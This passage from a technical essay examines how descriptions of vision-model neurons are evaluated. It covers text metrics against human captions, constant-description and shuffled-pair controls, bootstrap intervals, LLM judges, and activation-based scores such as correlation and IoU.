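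Comparing layers gives some further support. If noise is the problem, the constant's lead over the best method should be smaller in layers where annotators agree more. Five of the six pairs of layers fit this prediction under BERTScore and mpnet cosine, and four of six do under CLIP text cosine. But there are only four layers, their agreement scores are close together, and deeper layers differ in other ways too.

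Noise in the captions explains why the methods score low, but not why the constant description "depictions" scores high. If the captions were pure noise and the metric gave zero to any description unrelated to the caption, every method would score about zero, and so would "depictions". The constant can win only if the metric rewards something other than describing the neuron. Cosine similarity does this whenever the captions share a common direction, as the earlier calculation for central texts showed. "Depictions" may also benefit from captions that open with phrases like "picture of".

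Even on output neurons, CLIP text cosine and mpnet cosine rank MILAN and Network Dissection in opposite orders. Each of those neurons has one correct class name, with no annotator disagreement, so cleaner references alone won't make the metrics agree.

Both explanations are probably right. Better captions would let a good description score further above a generic one, and a metric that gave less credit for generic text would stop the constant from scoring highest. Scoring "depictions" against the 1,000 ImageNet class names would help to tell the two explanations apart. If "depictions" still came close to MILAN's 0.71 under CLIP and 0.28 under mpnet, noisy captions couldn't be the reason.

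Human ratings can have this problem too. Nobody showed workers the word "depictions", but if asked whether it accurately describes most of ten images, a worker could reasonably say yes, since every image depicts something.

### A different question changes the human ranking

All these comparisons use ratings of top images as the human judgment. Oikarinen and colleagues object that such ratings measure only recall. In a later study, they showed workers a description and a set of images and asked them to mark the images that contained the concept. They then estimated how well those marks correlated with the neuron's activations over the whole ImageNet validation set. The study covered 100 neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer, with 90 images per description and two workers per image.

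By this measure, CLIP-Dissect beats Describe-and-Dissect, with an average correlation of 0.160 against 0.120. Most of the difference comes from the transformer. For ResNet-50, the result depends on how the researchers combined the workers' answers:

| Network | Information used | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Workers only | 0.150 | 0.158 |
| ResNet-50 | Workers and SigLIP | 0.182 | 0.166 |
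| Vision transformer | Workers only | 0.123 | 0.067 |
| Vision transformer | Workers and SigLIP | 0.186 | 0.090 |

SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, supplied a first guess about whether each image contained the concept. With standard errors of about 0.01, the ResNet-50 results are close to a tie. Even a tie is a big change from the earlier study, in which workers chose Describe-and-Dissect as best more than twice as often as CLIP-Dissect on the same network. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models describe the top images too specifically, so their descriptions don't fit images that activate the neuron more weakly. They also find that the quality of these descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron.

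The study left out MILAN because it had done poorly in a fully automatic version of the test, in which SigLIP replaced the workers. For ResNet-50, that version gave scores of 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.153 for Describe-and-Dissect, 0.124 for Network Dissection and 0.092 for MILAN. If we therefore put MILAN last, the order becomes CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, MILAN. Against this order, mpnet cosine has a tau of 1/3, while CLIP text cosine and BERTScore have −1/3, which exactly swaps their earlier values. As far as three methods can show, which metric agrees with people depends on what people had to judge.

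BERTScore ranks MILAN far above Network Dissection, but neither human ranking supports that large a lead. Raters of top images found the two methods nearly tied, and Network Dissection scored higher on the automatic test for both networks.

### Why the rankings aren't directly comparable

Bai and colleagues had workers rate descriptions of neurons in ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, but computed the text scores on neurons in ResNet-152. The workers rated descriptions from MILAN's strongest version, while the text scores used a version trained only on Places365 networks, to keep the captions out of its training data. MILAN may therefore have been at a disadvantage in the text scores.

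Bai and colleagues also selected images differently for the ratings and the text scores. They used mean activation for the ratings, as CLIP-Dissect does, and maximum activation for the text scores, to match how Hernandez and colleagues had selected images for the annotators. They acknowledge that maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better in the ratings too. The raters' images also had no highlighting, although MILAN describes highlighted regions. Bai and colleagues relied instead on crops of the most active regions, which they say can provide similar information, but a description like "the edges of things" may be hard to confirm from a crop.

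Bai and colleagues designed the rating study, selected the images with their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, and reported that it won. The workers gave the ratings, and the margin is probably too wide for the choice of images alone to explain. But the researchers advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". Three of the five also worked on the later study, in which Describe-and-Dissect did much worse. Reporting that result is evidence of their honesty, although two of the three had also developed that study's winning method, Linear Explanations.

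Raters compare a description with images, while text metrics compare it with a caption. If the caption is poor, a metric could measure textual similarity well and still rank methods differently from the raters. Murlidaran and Eckstein avoided this problem by having people compare text with text. No one has done the same for neuron descriptions, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the metrics and how much from the captions.

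### The missing comparison for individual neurons

Averages for three or four methods can't show whether a metric gives higher scores to better descriptions of a particular neuron. Testing that requires human ratings and text-similarity scores for the same descriptions, and no one appears to have published a correlation between them. The correlation can't be calculated from the existing data, because the rated neurons have no captions in MILANNOTATIONS.

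The closest results concern other scores. Bai and colleagues took 500 random pairs of ResNet-50 output neurons and found a correlation of 0.44 between the similarity of their top images and the CLIP text cosine between their descriptions. CLIP text cosine therefore carries some information about what neurons respond to, at least for descriptions from one method. Oikarinen and Weng compared human judgments of individual neurons with CLIP-Dissect's own measure of how well a word matches a neuron's activations. Neurons above a cutoff on that measure had an average human score of 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for the rest.

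The missing study would cost about $25. At the eight cents per response that Bai and colleagues paid, that would cover three workers rating several descriptions of each of that paper's 103 neurons. With that many neurons, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.47, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful metric from a worthless one, but not to choose between two similar metrics.

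The correlation between metric scores and human ratings should be calculated separately for each method as well as for all descriptions together. A metric might rank CLIP-Dissect's labels correctly against each other and still score all of them too low because they are single words. It would then be useful for finding a method's bad descriptions, but not for deciding which method is best.

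## Controls and reporting for a trustworthy comparison

The captions, the encoder, the form of the descriptions and the mix of layers can each change which method scores highest. Researchers can guard against this by fixing these choices in advance and running a few quick controls.

### A scoring procedure

The order of the steps matters because someone who has already seen the scores may be tempted to pick settings that suit a favored method.

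1. Fix the references. Choose the neurons and captions, and plan to report both the mean and the maximum of each neuron's three scores. If a method learned from human captions, as MILAN did, test it on a network whose captions it never saw.
2. Name the metric completely. For an embedding metric, give the encoder and its version, plus the layer, idf setting and rescaling for BERTScore. For BLEU, give the longest n-gram, the smoothing method and any pooling of counts. A perturbation test belongs here, before anyone scores a real method.
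3. Put every text in the same form. Remove capitals and openings such as "picture of", rewrite logical formulas as ordinary phrases, and apply the same rules to the captions. Report the scores before and after, so that readers can see how much of a gap came from form.
4. Run three controls: a constant description, a held-out human caption and shuffled pairs.
5. Compare the methods on exactly the same neurons, with a paired bootstrap to put an interval around each gap.
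6. Report each layer separately as well as the average.
7. Have people judge how well a small sample of descriptions agrees with the captions, and check the metric against their answers.

### Three controls

A constant description gives every neuron the same text, so its score shows how well a method can score without any information about the neurons. Because a weak description is too easy to beat, it makes sense to try several dozen generic phrases on neurons outside the test set and keep the best. "Depictions", which beat three real methods, is an obvious candidate.

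A held-out human caption shows what a person's caption would score under the same conditions as a method's description. The researcher removes one of a neuron's three captions, scores both that caption and each method's description against the other two, repeats this for each caption, and averages the results. Compared with scoring against all three captions, this leaves a method's score unchanged if the researcher takes the mean across captions, because each caption still carries a third of the weight. If the researcher keeps the maximum instead, the method's score usually falls.

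Shuffling the pairs, so that each description is scored against a different neuron's captions, gives each method its own baseline. This baseline includes any similarity unrelated to the neuron, such as similarity from stock phrases or from the direction that all CLIP text vectors share. Held-out captions should be shuffled in the same way. If they score barely higher against captions of their own neuron than against those of another, the reference captions contain little information about individual neurons.

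Omitting a baseline can reverse a result, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. In an earlier study, people saw images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. They were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for a vision transformer. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer, apparently by ruling out whatever the weakly activating images showed. The transformer is ahead when scores are measured from these baselines, at about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

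### Why shuffled pairs cancel a constant description

Let s(i, j) be the score of neuron i's description against neuron j's captions. With N neurons,

matched mean = (1/N) Σᵢ s(i, i)

mismatched mean = (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(i, j)

If every neuron gets the same description, the score of neuron i's description against neuron j's captions depends only on j, so s(i, j) = tⱼ. The matched mean is the average of the t values. The mismatched sum includes each tⱼ N − 1 times, once for every other neuron, so it equals (N − 1) Σⱼ tⱼ. Dividing by N(N − 1) gives the same average, so the matched mean minus the mismatched mean is exactly zero.

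The proof makes no assumption about the metric, so it applies to BLEU, BERTScore and both cosine similarities. It does require every neuron's captions to appear equally often among the mismatched pairs. A single shuffle that gives each neuron the captions of exactly one other neuron meets this condition, but a random sample of pairs usually doesn't.

In this invented example, three neurons respond to animal legs, horizontal lines and sea life:

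| Description | Captions of neuron 1 | Captions of neuron 2 | Captions of neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog legs", for neuron 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| "stripes", for neuron 2 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| "fish", for neuron 3 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| "depictions", for every neuron | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The constant wins on the plain mean, but the specific method wins after the subtraction:

| Method | Matched mean | Mismatched mean | Difference |
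|---|---|---|---|
| Specific descriptions | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| "depictions" | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |

The subtraction also works one neuron at a time, as the neuron's matched score minus the average score of the other neurons' descriptions against the same captions. The specific method gets 0.14, 0.17 and 0.14, which again average 0.15, and the constant gets zero for every neuron.

A method could still score above zero against a network-wide shuffle by calling every early neuron "colors and lines" and every late one "animals and objects", because captions differ between layers. Shuffling only within layers would reduce that score to exactly zero.

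The subtraction unfairly lowers the scores of correct descriptions when many neurons do the same thing. In a classifier of satellite images, Bai and colleagues found that 42% of the neurons in one layer had descriptions about fishing. If the human captions for these neurons were also about fishing, a correct description would match another neuron's captions as well as its own, and the difference would be close to zero.

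### Does a description pick out its own neuron?

Retrieval uses the same matrix to measure how often descriptions match their own neurons best, rather than by how much. A description succeeds if the neuron whose captions give it the highest score is the one it was written for. The specific method succeeds for all three neurons above. "Depictions" always scores highest against neuron 2's captions, so it succeeds once. Unless scores tie, using the same description for all N neurons gives exactly one success, the number expected from guessing.

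Success rates are easier to compare across encoders than cosines because the chance rate is the same for every encoder. But success rates depend on the number of candidates, so papers should all use the same number. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses ten in a related test, in which a language model is given evidence about a neuron-like feature and must choose the right description. For vision neurons, the nine wrong candidates should describe other neurons in the same layer, since telling an edge detector from a dog detector is too easy.

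### Intervals and layers

Some neurons have captions that are easy for any method to match. A paired comparison removes much of this variation in difficulty by subtracting one method's score from the other's for each neuron. The bootstrap then samples as many neurons as the test contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and averages their differences. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives a 95% confidence interval for the average difference between the methods.

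Suppose two methods describe the same 103 neurons, each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across neurons, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. The per-neuron differences then have a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(2 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.095, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is about ±0.018. If each method had described a different set of 103 neurons, the interval would be about ±0.041.

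In the comparison by Dani and colleagues, DeViL's average BERTScore is 0.02 higher than MILAN's but only 0.001 higher than ClipCap's. Under the same assumptions, an interval of ±0.02 would require about 90 neurons, while ±0.001 would require about 35,000, more than MILANNOTATIONS contains. DeViL's lead over ClipCap is therefore too small to confirm with this dataset unless their scores are much more closely correlated than assumed. The interval accounts only for the choice of neurons, and a different encoder or another training run could also change the gap.

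Averages over a whole network can hide large differences between layers. In Bai and colleagues' test on human captions, MILAN's mpnet cosine rises from 0.08 in layer 1 to 0.20 in layer 4, while Describe-and-Dissect's stays between 0.09 and 0.12, so which method scores higher depends on the layer. More than half of the 3,904 neurons with captions in each ResNet152 are in the last block, so an average over neurons mostly reflects that block.

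### People and language models as judges of agreement

The last step of the procedure tests the metric itself. People see a description and a human caption, without any images, and rate how closely the two agree. About a hundred pairs, spread over methods, layers and scores, would show whether the metric tracks their ratings and whether it favors one method's style. Leaving out the images keeps bad captions from counting against the metric. *RAWDet-7* (2026), which introduces an object-detection dataset, used a similar design in which participants rated the similarity of two descriptions of the same object from 0 to 10 and were told to ignore the image.

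A language model can extend these judgments to thousands of pairs. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to rate descriptions of features inside a language model against reference descriptions. Its instructions included example scores, such as 2 out of 5 for "dogs and cats" against "farm animals", and told it to choose 5 when unsure between 4 and 5. As a check, one person judged which description in each of 100 pairs better matched its reference. The person and the model agreed on 64 pairs and made opposite choices on only 3. On the other 33, only one of them judged the descriptions tied.

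*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) found similar agreement when Qwen2.5 models scored how consistent in meaning each list of five answers was. The models matched the consensus of two experts exactly on 66% of lists and came within one point on 91%. *RAWDet-7* warns that open models correlate poorly with human judges, but the Qwen2.5 models are open and reached about 0.80 in the test above. A judge's reliability evidently depends on the task, so it needs testing on neuron descriptions. Current models are well ahead of Qwen2.5 and may agree with people more often.

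Judges can spread scores much further apart than BERTScore does. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a test of language models on Greek examinations, one model's answers scored 66% with BERTScore and 31% with a judge, while another model's answers to a different exam scored 69% and 83%. BERTScore gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer that the judge scored 0. But the judge sometimes scored wrong answers too high, giving them a quarter of the marks for effort.

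Several precautions make a judge more trustworthy:

- Run it with the two texts in both orders and average the scores, as *Judge's Verdict* (2025) does to reduce bias toward one position.
- Give it short phrases. *LatentLens* (2026) found that a judge comparing text with image regions was more reliable on single words than on sentences, where it tended to find associations that might not exist.
- Compare it with several people. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a judge passed a test of whether it could replace any of three graduate students, although the test includes an allowance in the model's favor.
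- Give it the constant description and the shuffled pairs as well.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how researchers can also use a set of human-labeled examples to correct for a judge's errors. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the descriptions that people call a match and 20% of those they reject. If it accepts 60% of a method's descriptions, the share x that people would call a match satisfies 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.6, so x is 57%. If the judge wrongly accepts 35% of another method's bad descriptions, perhaps because they are vague, and again accepts 60% overall, x is 45%. Researchers therefore need to measure the judge's error rates separately for each method.

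### When there is no single correct text

Better judges can't make up for bad reference captions. Oikarinen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many neurons have no single correct description that researchers could find, and that for these it is better to measure how well a description fits the neuron's activity. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) add in *CoSy* that annotators see only the few images that activate a neuron most, so a description can match their captions perfectly and still be wrong about other images.

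Li and colleagues provide evidence that references can be wrong, although a language model wrote theirs, not people. They examined 100 descriptions to which the judge had given the lowest possible score. The reference was vague or wrong in 43.5% of cases, and the judge was wrong in another 11%. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "rather than". The reference called it "technical terms", while the low-scoring description correctly mentioned comparisons and contrasts. Descriptions from one of their trained models scored only 76 out of 100 for agreement with the references, but another model predicted the features' activity slightly better from those descriptions than from the references, with a correlation of 0.451 against 0.433.

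A neuron that responds to two things can still have a correct description, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". People may also be able to agree more than MILANNOTATIONS suggests. Colin and colleagues extracted features intended to respond to one concept each, then had participants describe them. For six vision models, the typical cosine between different people's descriptions of a feature was 0.43 to 0.52 with an MPNet encoder, compared with 0.12 for Bai and colleagues' 103 neurons. Some of the difference may come from sentence form, because participants wrote one-sentence descriptions. Scoring shuffled pairs, which match descriptions of different features, would settle this, but Colin and colleagues' paper doesn't report such a score.

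Another advantage of human captions is that they don't depend on a fixed vocabulary or on a model's ability to find a concept in images. They can mention "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which an image-labeling model may not recognize.

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues treat their BERTScores mainly as a sanity check and say that the final test is whether people can act on the descriptions. In one test, they trained a classifier on images, half of which had the class name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on new images with random and usually wrong names. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points when they deleted 13 neurons whose MILAN descriptions mentioned text, words or letters. A similar procedure that ignored the descriptions gained less than one point. The gain from using the descriptions was 3.1 points when they chose how many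 neurons to delete without using the misleading images. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on reference texts, but it tests MILAN's descriptions on only one topic.

### Checks against images and activations

The main alternatives to text similarity compare a description with images or with the neuron's activity. The earlier pets example, in which a neuron fires on two dogs and a cat but not on three other animals, shows why the choice of score matters. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description, and precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. IoU is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

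| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, recall alone scores the overly broad description "animal" as highly as "pet", and precision alone does the same for the overly narrow "dog". Ratings of a neuron's top-activating images measure only recall, because raters never see images that don't activate it.

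Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks. Both start with a correct concept and labels marking the images that contain it. The missing-labels test removes half of these labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. The table shows how often each score fell in tests on real vision and language models. The last column shows how well each score separated correct from incorrect descriptions of neurons with a known function, where 1 is perfect.

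| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUROC of the neuron's activations | 52.8% | 100% | 0.76 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, half the images from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Correlation between the labels and the neuron's activations does best, unless most of the images activate the neuron strongly. Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient for a good score.

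Correlation is expensive to measure with human raters, and their mistakes matter most for rare concepts. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that raters are wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images contain a concept and each image gets one rating, raters would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. The researchers therefore sample more of the images that activate the neuron strongly and that SigLIP links to the description, then reweight the answers to correct for this selection. This reduces the cost about 30-fold.

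They also treat each answer as evidence rather than fact. If a concept has a 1% chance of being in an image, three yes answers raise that chance to only 75%. Treating answers this way cuts the number of ratings about fivefold, and together the two steps reduced the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The method's weakness is that it depends on SigLIP, so raters will rarely see the right images for a concept that SigLIP can't recognize.

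Kopf and colleagues avoid raters by generating images from the description and comparing the neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary images. Their control, which resembles shuffled pairs, uses images from randomly chosen classes. For output neurons of a ResNet18, the control images had an AUROC of 0.47, compared with 0.98 for images generated from the correct class name. But this score fails the missing-labels test. Generated images of dogs would activate a pet neuron as reliably as images of pets in general, so "dog" could score as well as "pet". The score also depends on whether the image generator can draw what is described.

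Colin and colleagues compare text with images directly. They crop the most active region from each of a feature's nine top images and use CLIP to measure how well a person's free-text description fits the crops. Descriptions paired with images from other features average 0.19, which serves as the baseline, and the typical scores for the six vision models range from 0.253 to 0.274. The best model scores 8% higher than the worst, or a third higher after subtracting the baseline. This measure needs no reference caption, but it depends on how CLIP scores the images. It also uses only top images, so "animal" could fit the crops for a neuron that responds to pets about as well as "pet" does.
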